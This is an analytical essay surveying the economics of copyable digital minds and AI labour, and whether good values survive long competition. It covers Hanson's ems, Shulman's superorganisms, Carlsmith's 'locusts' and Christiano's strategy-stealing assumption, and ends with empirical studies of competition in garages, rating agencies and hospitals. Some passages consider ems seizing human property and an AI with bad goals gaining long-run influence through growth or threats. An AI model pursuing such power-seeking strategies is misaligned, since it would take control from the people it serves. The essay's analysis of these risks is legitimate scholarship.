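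Investors will favour minds over other machines as long as $20,000 spent on running another mind earns more than $20,000 spent on machines. This pushes the wage back towards the running cost, even though factories that can build computers quickly might also build other machines quickly.

Scarce energy would stop the growth earlier without making the copies richer. If competition for electricity raised the running cost to $40,000, the workforce would grow only about 21-fold. Each copy would earn twice as much as in the first example but spend all of it on running costs. A larger energy supply would lower the running cost and allow more copies. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek also consider that rapid AI-driven growth may eventually run into limits on land or energy.

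### The world of the ems

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) works out what kind of society this would produce. He expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and developers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. That range is wide. With a running cost of $20,000, it includes a wage of $80,000, and wages in the example reach that level when the workforce has only about doubled.

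*The Age of Em* (2016), a review of the book of the same name, asks whether wages would be 50 percent or 1 percent above subsistence. In its example, an em would have $10,000 a year to spare in the first case and $200 in the second.

In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson divides the wage into three parts: the cost of the hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If training a lawyer costs $1 million and 10,000 copies split the cost, each needs to recover only $100. Skill therefore earns little extra pay. In a passage from the book quoted by the economics website Econlib, Hanson predicts that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors, because lawyers would no longer cost much more than janitors.

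Employers would mostly choose copies of the best workers. Hanson expects most wages to go to about 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. Their members would be about as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medallists and heads of state, and might work 12 hours a day. Copies called "spurs" would do most of the work. An em (a brain emulation) makes them at the start of a working day, and they end or retire when it is over. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but the em learns nothing from the work of a spur that has ended.

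Humans couldn't earn wages in this world, but Hanson hopes they would live like retirees on the income from their property. Their share of the world's wealth would shrink while their total wealth grew quickly. People who own nothing but their ability to work would have no such income, so he advises buying other assets early.

Hanson doesn't think this future is bad. An em could be poor without being hungry, ill or in pain, and could spend its free time in beautiful virtual places. Near-subsistence wages have also been normal for most of history. Ems who copy themselves at low wages choose many poorer copies over one richer self, much as parents accept the expense of having children. If most ems find their lives worth living, Hanson argues, a world with a vast number of them does well by utilitarian standards.

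The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Hanson's book for Econlib (2016), doubts that employers would avoid using pain to motivate copied minds. Hanson thinks pain is a poor motivator, since modern employers rarely use it, but Caplan points out that free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and fear of execution motivated them.

Hanson responds to worries about slavery by arguing that low wages leave owners little to gain from it. In the example, an owner who refuses to pay an em's $20,000 wage still has to pay $20,000 to run it. But this argument considers only the gain from unpaid wages. If cruelty made an em 10 percent more productive, its owner would gain $2,000 a year in a market where competition has removed almost every other profit. Whether ems live well therefore depends partly on whether they have an enforced right to leave a bad employer.

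Caplan also questions whether human property would be safe. Fast ems could live through a hundred generations in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within those hundred generations would be about 40 percent. Hanson answers that ems would rely on the same laws and financial institutions as humans, so seizing human property would threaten their own. Caplan himself expects employers to select ems so docile that they would never revolt.

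### Bostrom's darker assessment

Bostrom agrees with much of the economics. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he expects human wages to fall to around the price of a digital substitute, perhaps below what a human needs to survive, and owners of capital to receive nearly all income.

He is less confident that anyone would enjoy the result. A companion guide, *Superintelligence 18*, reports his worry that most humans might barely get by on small savings or state support, unable to afford much of the medicine and entertainment available. The guide considers this unlikely if humans start with some capital, keep most of it, and don't let their own population grow too fast.

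Bostrom's concern for the digital minds is harder to answer. They might live much like slaves and enjoy it, because employers had selected minds that would. Employers would often find it convenient to make a copy and switch it off soon afterwards, which in a sense kills a person. Bostrom also isn't sure that brain emulations would be happy working all the time, since human pleasure and pain evolved for conditions unlike theirs. In the longer run, competition might even favour workers with no conscious experience at all.

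Much of this disagreement concerns what counts as a death. Hanson compares the end of a short-lived copy, or spur, to forgetting a party after drinking too much, since the original loses only one day's memories. If he is right, ending a spur is no tragedy, but if each spur is a separate person, an economy that relies on spurs kills enormous numbers of people every day. The people who agree to make spurs would mostly share Hanson's view, so their consent can't settle whether that view is correct.

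### Copies that act as one

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that the most successful ems might not compete with their own copies. A "superorganism" is a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Shulman suggests that a superorganism could save an em's state when it is rested and alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Each task would then get a worker at its best, which might multiply output severalfold.

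A superorganism could also give thousands of copies different kinds of training, keep the best performer and delete the rest. An em that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape such an experiment.

When wages only just cover the cost of hardware, even a small productivity advantage is decisive. Suppose ordinary ems earn $20,000 and spend all of it on hardware. If members of a superorganism produce 10 percent more, they can bid up to $22,000 for the same hardware and price out ordinary ems who live on their wages. Selection would therefore favour loyalty to the group.

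A government could ban such groups, but Shulman expects that countries without a ban would grow faster. If the economy doubled every few weeks, countries with bans might soon have to relax them or fall under foreign influence. Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Self-interested citizens would have good reason to refuse a first strike that would destroy an enemy but kill 90 percent of their own population, while a superorganism could treat the loss as routine and replace the dead with new copies run on captured hardware.

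Yet Shulman thinks superorganisms could help escape the trap. Two rival states could inspect each other with joint teams of copies, and regularly reset the copies to an earlier saved state so they couldn't carry secrets home. Such agreements might grow into a singleton able to limit copying. The copies' loyalty could also keep a dictatorship in power indefinitely, so Shulman wants people to select and test early emulations for good values.

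In the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that shared values are hard to maintain. Copies that learn different jobs grow apart, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned, so a group that keeps resetting everyone to one template loses that specialised knowledge. Hanson also thinks ordinary contracts could achieve most of the gains. For example, an em could agree, before making a copy, that the copy's life will end when it can no longer earn enough to support itself.

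Hanson's spurs already provide much of the productivity that Shulman describes, so he and Shulman differ mainly over how large and loyal the groups would become. Hanson's point about specialised learning is a good reason to doubt that one template would take over the whole economy. But someone would have to enforce his contracts against a copy that changes its mind, and loyal copies would not need that enforcement.

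### What could keep wages up

Hanson assumes that no group controls the supply of copies. A clan with a monopoly could keep its members' wages above their running cost by limiting the number of copies, though perhaps by less than one would expect. If a single clan controlled all copying in the wage example and wanted the largest total surplus, it would expand the workforce about 65-fold and charge about $28,600 per worker. It would keep wages near $100,000 only if it cared more about each member's comfort than about the group's total income.

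Governments could limit copying too. Hanson prefers a tax to a ban, because the extra output could make almost everyone better off. If each copy paid $30,000 a year in tax, its total cost would rise to $50,000, and copying would stop once the workforce had grown about tenfold. For each original worker, there would be about nine copies paying a total of about $270,000 a year in tax. Giving this money to the original workers would more than replace the wages they lost.

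If the government divided the tax revenue equally among humans and copies, each copy would get back about $27,000 of its tax, and copying would resume. Bostrom warns that when new minds receive resources from a common pool, whoever multiplies fastest collects the most. This problem doesn't arise if those who make a copy have to support it. One reader of *Superintelligence 18* therefore suggests giving each family of copies one vote and one basic income, however many members it has.

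Enforcement would be difficult. Under the tax, a copy earns $50,000 but costs only $20,000 to run, so someone who secretly enslaved one would gain $30,000 a year. Hanson makes this point in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* and compares ems to Russian peasants, whom landowners tied to the land when labour became scarce and wages would otherwise have risen. He thinks limits on copying could work with strong global coordination, but would require a great deal of surveillance.

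Ordinary obstacles might slow copying even without a law to restrict it. Caplan dismisses Hanson's forecast that the economy could double every month, arguing that planning rules, shortages of resources and many small failures would get in the way. If permission to build a data centre takes three years, the number of copies can't double every year. Such delays would give people more time to acquire capital and change the law, but wages would still fall towards the same level.

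The theory also requires minds that accept its terms, including the deletion of copies whose work is done. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought she dies. Someone who expects to survive that might also agree to delete a copy, though the cases differ. Few people would need to be willing, because copies of a handful of them could fill the labour market.

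However, selecting for willingness could undermine Hanson's picture of em society, because he often predicts what ems would do from what humans do now. Caplan objects that if employers copy only humble workaholics with little personal life, most of these predictions could be wrong. His objection would not weaken the wage forecast, since such workers would accept low pay more readily than most.

### Wages when the copies are AI

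Hanson's ems matter only if they arrive before AI that can do the same work more cheaply. *The Age of Em* assumes that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. In a talk about the book, Hanson says that researchers with at least 20 years in the field usually told him it had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability in that time. At that rate, human-level AI would take two to four centuries.

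That forecast now looks less plausible. AI systems already write software and handle purchases, while nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson accepted in 1994 that the upload era would end once human-level AI could run on hardware at a competitive cost. If such AI comes first, there may never be an em economy, and most of his predictions about clans, marriage and religion would not apply.

The wage argument also applies to minds that aren't human-like, and some of its assumptions are easier to meet with AI. A company that owns an AI model can run more copies without finding a person willing to be scanned or letting the copies keep any earnings above their running costs. But whether people's wages fall depends on what else is scarce.

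Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computing power ("compute") can do all valuable work. He concludes that wages move towards the value of the compute needed to replace a worker. For example, if replacing a lawyer takes 10 units of compute and each unit could earn $12,000 elsewhere, a client would pay a human lawyer up to $120,000. If each unit could earn only $1,000, the lawyer would get $10,000.

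In the example with a 214-fold workforce, new minds share a fixed stock of machines, so each adds less. In Restrepo's model, extra compute doesn't face such a limit and keeps its value in the long run. He expects average human wages to end up higher than before AGI, even as labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

Hanson expects wages to take a growing share of income, partly because he counts what ems earn as wages, whereas Restrepo counts the earnings of digital workers as a return on compute. A human lawyer in Restrepo's economy could be much better off than a digital one with the same earnings, because she doesn't need compute to stay alive. She would lose that advantage if data centres competed for the land and energy that provide her food and heating.

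Some jobs may stay with people because compute has better uses. According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo thinks AI might go mainly to work that is a bottleneck to future growth, such as developing fusion energy, and leave large parts of the labour market unchanged. *Superintelligence 17* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects rich people to pay well for human company and encouragement, for example from a doctor whose real role is closer to therapist or motivational coach.

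Wages can rise even while workers' share of income falls sharply. If labour's share falls from 60 percent to 6 percent but output per person grows 20-fold, the average wage doubles. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* describes an economy that could produce everything without people, but where people still earn high wages because they make the machines somewhat more productive. In the main example of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI likewise raises the real wage but reduces labour's share. These results require people and AI to be imperfect substitutes, and wages are less protected the closer AI comes to doing exactly what a person does.

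Wages also depend on competition between employers. In one example from *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), people are better at individual tasks, but AI becomes so good at coordination that a company staffed by AI gets more output from each worker as it grows. At first, small human firms survive alongside the AI companies and keep wages up. Once the AI companies are large enough, they drive the human firms out by undercutting them, and wages drop to whatever people could get without those employers. Losing even a small employer can therefore lower wages by more than its share of output would suggest.

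A wage recovery could also come too late for many workers. In the main model of Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017), automation lowers real wages at first and eventually raises them, but this can take generations. Only capitalists and skilled workers save in this model, so other workers have no investment income to offset the lower pay.

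## Whether costly values survive long competition

Falling wages need not hurt people who own AI systems and the computers they run on. But owners also compete with one another, and over a long enough period, how they want to use their wealth could determine who keeps it. An owner who spends part of her income on making people happy has less left to invest than one who cares only about growing her wealth. In a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values would survive such a contest even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

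Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and what those values favour. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith expects machines to outcompete humans at nearly all labour. Human values could still do well if AI earns the money and people decide how to use it.

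Training an AI to pursue a particular goal may take extra money and time, which AI researchers call an alignment tax. Carlsmith points out that pursuing the goal may also be expensive. An AI whose owner forbids it to lie can't win a customer by lying. Better alignment research would make this rule cheaper to teach, but the owner would still lose that customer.

### Rivals who like the result

Carlsmith's hardest case is an actor that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, which he calls a "locust". If one of the fish farmers liked dirty water, the others couldn't win him over with a pact to clean the lake. By the usual definition this isn't a multipolar trap, since one of the competitors has got what he wants. Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch doesn't distinguish clearly enough between multipolar traps and this problem.

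In an arms race, two rivals who would rather use their resources for something else can both gain from a treaty, if they trust each other to keep it. This is true even of an AI with a pointless goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips, because steel that goes into weapons can't become paperclips. But a "locust", which wants only to spread as fast as possible, would enjoy building the weapons. It would burn up one galaxy without regret to reach the next 1 percent faster.

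No such actor exists today, and Carlsmith admits that he picked a rival nobody could bargain with. But competition could produce partial locusts gradually. People who want money to help others may come to want it for its own sake, and if that makes them richer, their habits and institutions will spread.

### Minds without leisure and colonists without rest

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes two ways in which competition could remove what makes life worth living. In one scenario, digital minds replace parts of themselves with standard modules that do the job better, until nothing conscious remains. In the other, they stay conscious but give up humour, art, play and love, because these take time away from work.

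Bostrom suggests that people enjoy activities like dancing and joking partly because these were once hard-to-fake signs of health and ability. If an employer can test a copyable mind directly, the mind doesn't need to dance or tell jokes to show what it can do. Minds that kept these pleasures would do less work per hour of computing, and their share of the population would shrink. Bostrom concludes that preventing this would require a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

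In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) applies similar reasoning to space settlement. In his model, a colony grows at one star and launches probes towards others, and the surviving probes found new colonies. He assumes that colonists vary in what they value, that the process lasts a very long time, and that nobody can enforce a claim to a star before reaching it.

Suppose a colony at the frontier launches 1,000 probes and ten survive. It could instead send them on a faster journey that only one in 1,000 survives, and still leave one successor. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. Speeds at the frontier keep rising until, on average, only one probe from each colony survives, because any colonists who went even faster would die out. At that point, everything a frontier colony produces goes into replacing the probes it loses.

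The losses could be enormous. In one of Hanson's results, a trillion ordinary probes do no better than a million that are twice as tough, because about one probe survives from either fleet. In *The Great Filter*, he says more generally that others will outnumber colonists who travel too slowly, stay too long or choose not to reproduce.

Hanson compares the first wave of colonization to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. Resources that can't support fast growth would remain, and slower colonists could follow and use them. If they set out from the same place at 79 percent of the first wave's speed, they would reach about half as much volume.

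In an email exchange from the same year, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions, leaving the interiors almost untouched. Hanson doubted this would last long, but said someone would have to build a model to find out.

The result also depends on the length of each journey. According to *Space races*, Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Crossing a billion light years in hops of 10 light years takes 100 million generations. Colonists who could cross 100 million light years at a time would need only ten generations, and might arrive with much the same values as the people who sent them.

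### Growing first and spending later

The main reply to these arguments is that an actor with good values can do whatever a locust does and then use its gains for something better. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a proof that in certain board games the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it too.

In Christiano's version, for any strategy an AI with bad goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a strategy that would gain them about as much influence. Suppose such an AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and copy whatever it does. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans would keep 99 percent of the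 total influence. Christiano doesn't think the assumption is exactly true, but he considers it a reasonable starting point.

The reply depends heavily on when actors spend. Suppose two actors start with equal wealth and earn 10 percent a year, compounded continuously. One reinvests everything. The other consumes 5 percent of its income, so its wealth grows at 9.5 percent. After 200 years, the spender owns 27 percent of their combined wealth. If it had postponed all its consumption, it would still own half and would have about 2.6 times as much to spend as the early spender had consumed and saved put together.

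Under the share-growth rule, the spender's relative loss depends on the total amount of growth. If the rival's wealth multiplies by *F* while the spender consumes a fraction *c* of its income, the spender's wealth relative to the rival's falls by a factor of *F* to the power *c*. The table shows the spender's final share if the two start with equal wealth.

| Share of income consumed | Rival grows a millionfold | Rival grows a trillionfold | Rival grows a trillion trillionfold |
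|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | 43% | 37% |
| 5% | 33% | 20% | 6% |
| 20% | 6% | 0.4% | 0.002% |

Faster growth brings the outcome of competition sooner but doesn't change it. Costly values can therefore survive for a long time if they reduce growth only slightly or if little growth remains.

A spender can also grow richer while its share falls. After 200 years, the spender in the example is about 180 million times richer than it was at the start. Its smaller share hurts it only if it has to defend itself or outbid its rival for something scarce, such as land or energy.

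In 2012 Shulman applied the idea of postponed spending to Hanson's problem. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start colonising an empty universe at about the same time. The Locusts want only to expand, while the Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy people. A Eudaimonian probe would already need an AI, star maps and extensive engineering knowledge. An instruction to create happy lives at the end would take up almost no space and might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. At that rate, it would fall a hundredth of a light year behind over 10 billion light years.

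If the Locusts were 1 percent faster, the gap would be 100 million light years, about a thousand times the width of our galaxy. So Shulman's argument fails if the Locusts can go noticeably faster by burning things that the Eudaimonians want to keep. Shulman replies that the Eudaimonians would burn them too, for as long as they gained more from the extra speed than they lost by the burning.

This works only because the race ends. As the universe expands, distant galaxies move out of reach, so eventually no unclaimed stars remain within reach. The Eudaimonians would then have no reason to burn the last stars they settled, and could use them for happy lives instead. In a universe without limits, even a tiny speed penalty would eventually be decisive, and an actor that waited for the race to finish before acting on its values would never act on them.

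Waiting for billions of years also takes a lot of self-control. Shulman replied that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. Hanson's model offers some support, because selection at the frontier favours patience about investments that keep up with the colonisation wave. In the model, colonists stay at a star until growth there begins to slow.

Patient colonists must also keep their original goals over many generations. If 1 percent of colonies lost those goals in each generation, only 37 percent would still have them after 100 generations. Shulman expects computers to do much better than animals, since they can compare spare copies of their instructions and correct errors. If only one colony in a million lost its goals per generation, 99 percent would still have them after 10,000 generations. But error correction protects only what the designers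 wrote down, and it wouldn't help a civilisation whose leaders decide that they prefer growth.

### Costs that can't wait

An actor can postpone a party but not honesty, since a company that lies for 200 years and then stops has not been honest. Carlsmith lists rules against lying, cheating and stealing among the possible disadvantages of good values. He also worries that the most competitive strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. Someone who opposes these things could not copy that strategy without causing them.

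The earlier table also applies to such rules. If a rule against fraud reduces growth from 10 to 9.9 percent, it has the same effect as consuming 1 percent of income, and its followers still have a 43 percent share after a rival has grown a trillionfold. A rule that reduces growth by a fifth leaves its followers with 0.4 percent. Whether good values survive therefore depends on how much growth the forbidden acts would add, and nobody has measured that for an economy run by advanced AI.

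Caution can also make an actor fall behind. A civilisation may want to think carefully before sending out probes it can't recall, while a reckless rival launches at once. In the example with 10 percent growth, an actor that stands still for its first ten years falls as far behind as one that consumes 5 percent of its income for two centuries. Christiano proposes gathering resources that are useful for many purposes and deciding later how to use them. This avoids most of the delay caused by uncertainty about goals, but not the delay caused by uncertainty about whether the launch itself is safe.

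People who need food or medicine now can't wait either. Suppose an owner has $100 million, earns 10 percent a year, and spends $500,000 a year on other people's basic needs. If she keeps her spending at $500,000 while her income grows, it reduces her fortune as much as giving away $5 million at the start would. After 200 years, she has 49 percent of the combined wealth of herself and a rival who started with the same fortune and reinvested everything. If she instead always spends 5 percent of her income, she has 27 percent.

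Christiano likewise treats spending on the present mostly as a one-time disadvantage. If humans own 99 percent of the world's resources but put only a tenth of them towards the long run, an AI that owns the other 1 percent and invests all of it might gain about 9 percent of the long-run influence. He adds that the majority could recover some of this by taxing savers. However, investing requires a surplus, and copied minds on subsistence wages would need everything they earn to keep running.

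### Threats and attacks

Humans also depend on clean water, farmland and working lungs, so a rival could threaten them with an engineered plague. Humans can't make the same threat against an AI that doesn't get ill, although the AI would have other weak points, such as chip factories and power stations. Christiano mentions the extreme option of storing people somewhere safe and reviving them later, but expects most people would hate a world where this was necessary.

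A rival could also attack through persuasion. If an AI's goal is to do whatever its owner wants, a rival can redirect the AI by changing the owner's mind. People could protect themselves by cutting off contact with strangers, but they may value that contact too much to give it up. A simple slogan might also win converts faster than a subtle view of what makes life good, even if more people would accept the subtle view after careful thought.

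A small group may be able to make threats that a large one can't imitate. Suppose a minority with 1 percent of all resources threatens to destroy everything unless the others give it half. The majority does better by refusing only if it thinks the chance that the minority will carry out the threat is below about 49 percent. If the majority made the same threat, it would risk its 99 percent to gain at most 1 percent.

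Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is. He notes that a majority can stop a minority from doing harm without copying it. The majority would have to find the minority's weapon in time. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that might let someone with few resources destroy everything. Preventing it could require policing everywhere.

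Even without such weapons, postponed spending works only if people can defend what they have saved. Suppose a locust and a defender have equal resources, and the locust puts all of its own into attack. If stopping each dollar of attack costs the defender 10 cents, she can spend 90 percent of her resources on what she values. If it costs 50 cents, she can spend half. If it costs a dollar or more, she will never have anything left to spend on what she values.

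Carlsmith says people often tell him confidently that defenders would have the advantage in space, and their confidence surprises him. The commenter who raised vacuum decay guesses that there is about an 80 percent chance that defence is easier, and that letting locusts compete freely would lose roughly 20 percent of the future's expected value.

Distance should help the defender, since an attacker would have to cross light years. Shulman also notes that someone who couldn't hold a star system forever could use its resources quickly. This would help short-term projects more than it would help a plan to draw energy from the system slowly over trillions of years.

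### Can competition create good values?

The opposite view is that competition produced many good values. Humans evolved through a long struggle to survive and reproduce, and they ended up with affection, friendship and curiosity. Perhaps another long competition would also produce something worth having.

In an online debate, one participant thought that competition can produce goodness, though it doesn't always, and that it did so in human evolution. The participant also thought cooperation may be a common result. But cooperation among future minds might exclude humans, or look nothing like what people now call good. A critic replied that humans evolved to cooperate with others of similar power. The critic used people's treatment of other animals as a guide to how a far more capable AI might treat people.

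The critic's objection is serious. Even a locust might keep its promises to a useful ally, but, as Hendrycks argues, people may eventually have little to offer a much more capable AI. The human example is also weak evidence because humans are judging their own values. Any species would probably approve of many of the feelings evolution gave it, so we can infer little from human approval about whether people would like the winners of a different competition.

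Carlsmith imagines that a locust civilisation would keep learning and would need extreme intelligence to build spaceships and outwit its rivals. It might also be varied, like an ecosystem, if no single strategy beats all the others. If every mind that can model itself is conscious, the locusts would be conscious. He is less hopeful that they would feel pleasure, and he doubts that efficient things are always beautiful, citing missiles as a counterexample. He compares such a future to nature today, which some people admire and others find full of suffering.

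On that picture, losing to locusts wouldn't mean losing everything. But Carlsmith thinks the chance of a really terrible result is high enough that nobody should simply let the competition run.

In the discussion after Carlsmith's talk, a questioner argued that markets make competitors serve other people's preferences, so developing AI for a market might reward goodness. Carlsmith answered that markets serve people in proportion to what they can pay. If most of the money belonged to one AI that wanted staples and another that wanted paperclips, the market would supply them with excellent factories, and everyone who wanted something else would get very little.

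### Keeping locusts out

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require people to restrain some kinds of competition. They might forbid anyone to create a locust, or limit weapons, reproduction and the settlement of space. This also frightens him, because an authority strong enough to stop every dangerous newcomer could crush harmless ones too, and a world without competition might stop learning. He compares such an authority to the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him.

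Such control might also fail, because selection acts on companies, ideas and factions within a government as well as on whole civilisations, and an authority that stopped one kind of competition might overlook other kinds. Another questioner suggested allowing every set of values except those of locusts, which would require much less control. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if locusts were the only danger, but he wanted to check the other possible disadvantages of good values one by one.

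A civilisation that had given up competing might also meet aliens who hadn't. Carlsmith accepts that it would then lose, or get caught in an arms race. He guesses that life is too rare for anyone else to be close enough to reach us.

Any restraint on space colonists would have to come early. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that whether our descendants strip their surroundings or preserve them depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. A government could inspect a probe and its instructions before the first launch, but after that it would have to catch a machine travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

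## When competition rewards care: evidence from other industries

Carlsmith's questioner hoped that markets would reward good AI, because companies have to please somebody else. Economists have measured how competition affects honesty and safety in ordinary industries, and found that it sometimes improves conduct and sometimes worsens it.

The economist Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, starts with a business owner who would like to behave well, and treats ethical conduct as something people buy more of as they get richer. Suppose a shoemaker would give up as much as a tenth of what she could earn to avoid employing children. If she could earn $100,000 a year by employing them, and hiring only adults costs her $8,000, she hires adults. Then her rivals start employing children and cut their prices, and the most she could earn falls to $60,000. She will now give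 up at most $6,000, so she employs children too, even though her values haven't changed.

The argument applies only to misconduct that saves money. A firm that bribes a customs officer to reduce its tariffs can undercut honest rivals, and neither the firm nor the officer has any reason to report the bribe. A firm that has to pay a bribe for a permit it was already entitled to has higher costs and a reason to complain. Competition between firms spreads the first kind of bribe. Shleifer thinks the second kind persists partly because some governments sell official posts, and an honest official can't earn back what the post cost.

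He doubts that consumers, moral appeals or regulators can usually resist this pressure. Appeals work best on those with money to spare, such as Nike or a university with a large endowment. He still expects competition to improve conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer. Once growth lifts the shoemaker's possible income back to $80,000, she can afford adult workers again. Richer societies also spend more on enforcing their laws, and their moral views tend to become less tribal.

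This reply offers little reassurance when the harm is irreversible, because the growth may come too late to prevent it. It also depends on the people who want better conduct getting a share of the new income, which they might not if AI does most of the work.

Other theorists are less pessimistic about the short run. Dewatripont and Tirole (*The Morality of Markets*, 2023) conclude that intense competition doesn't crowd out the ethics of suppliers who care about the consequences of their actions, although it may lower the standards of non-profits and unusually ethical suppliers. In a model by Thanassoulis (2022), a market with many small firms is not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction.

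### Customers who want leniency

New York requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer's repairs are worth far more than the test fee.

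*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. It compared cars of the same make and model, allowing for age, mileage and neighbourhood. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles of a station raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 7 percent of cars fail, this means that for each extra rival, stations passed a little over one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The effect of the first rival was about three times as large, and pass rates kept rising until a station had five or six rivals.

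Garages with many neighbours might differ from others in ways unrelated to competition, so the researchers looked for places where competition shouldn't matter. Stations that test only their own fleets, such as those of police departments and universities, did not pass more cars when they had more neighbours. The effect also depended on the car's age. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes in a car's computer, but this leaves some of the computer's self-checks incomplete. The rules allow two incomplete checks on cars from 2000 or earlier and only one on newer cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

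The study gives strong evidence that competition caused some of the cheating, but not that it caused most of it. Earlier studies that Bennett and colleagues cite estimate that 20 to 50 percent of cars that should fail the test pass it through fraud, far more than one extra garage nearby could explain. The comparison between old and new cars is encouraging for regulators, because a test that was harder to fake seems to have removed the effect of competition without closing any garages.

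Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. They grade how likely companies are to repay their debts. Investors rely on these grades, but the companies being graded pay for them. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where the rating agency Fitch grew faster with those where it grew more slowly, using 19,630 ratings of firms from 1995 to 2006. When Fitch's share of an industry rose by 14 percentage points (one standard deviation), the older agencies' ratings rose by the equivalent of a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five. With stricter controls, the estimate fell to one in nine and was only weakly significant.

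The ratings also became less informative. In one version of the analysis, low-rated firms were 7.7 times as likely as high-rated firms to default within three years where Fitch's market share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was large. Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that agencies protect their reputations for the sake of future profits, which competition reduces. Mistakes also take a long time to show, because agencies first rate many bonds 10 or 20 years before repayment is due.

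Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute the rise in ratings. They find no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after adjusting for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule out such differences by predicting Fitch's growth from its position in 1995. Still, the disagreement makes credit ratings a less secure example than the garages.

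Even if Becker and Milbourn are right about corporate bonds, competition doesn't corrupt every business that sells judgements. They mention a study of insurance companies' ratings, which improved when a second agency entered the market. Another study found that competition among stock analysts had good effects. Investors pay the analysts indirectly, and because the forecasts are short-term, clients soon learn who was wrong.

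### Patients who want to survive

In 2006 England's National Health Service let patients choose where to have planned operations. The government paid hospitals a fixed price for each procedure, so a hospital that wanted more income had to attract more patients. The reform had the most effect where patients had several hospitals within reach.

Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, used records of 433,325 heart-attack patients treated between 2002 and 2008. Adjusted for patients' characteristics, the 30-day death rate fell about equally fast in areas with high and low potential competition before the reform. After the reform, it fell 0.31 percentage points a year faster where competition was one standard deviation higher. The death rate averaged 13.8 percent over the whole period. If the difference lasted three years, about nine more patients in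 every thousand would survive.

Hospitals weren't competing for heart attack patients, since ambulances usually take them to the nearest hospital. The researchers chose heart attacks partly because this prevents a hospital from improving its figures by attracting healthier patients. They think competition for planned operations improved management, which then helped all patients.

*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) studied the same reform with data from 160 hospitals, each discharging about 68,000 patients a year, and also found that competition saved lives. Patients seem to have used their new freedom sensibly. *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality* (Gaynor, Propper and Seiler) found that the reform changed where people went for heart bypass surgery, and that more of them survived it.

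Most patients have a given operation only once, so they can't learn from experience which hospital is good at it. Their family doctors can, because they refer many patients and see how those patients do afterwards. Cooper and colleagues argue that this gave hospitals a reason to care about results that a single patient could not have judged.

Results were worse under an earlier reform in the 1990s, when English hospitals competed on price as well as quality. Two studies found more heart-attack deaths where competition was greater. The hospitals may have moved money into cutting waiting times, which everyone could see. But fixed prices aren't enough by themselves. In California, one study found that competition for patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, increased deaths, and tentatively attributed this to Medicare paying hospitals too little. New York's garages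 also had fixed prices, but many drivers just want their cars to pass, whereas patients want to live. When competitors can't compete on price, they offer more of whatever customers notice.

Overall, the hospital evidence leans towards a benefit from competition, but studies disagree. *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe* (Timofeyev, Goldenova and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 studies published since 2015. Eight found that competition was associated with better care, at least in the short term. One found that it was associated with worse care, two had mixed results and three found no clear relationship.

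### Banks and experiments

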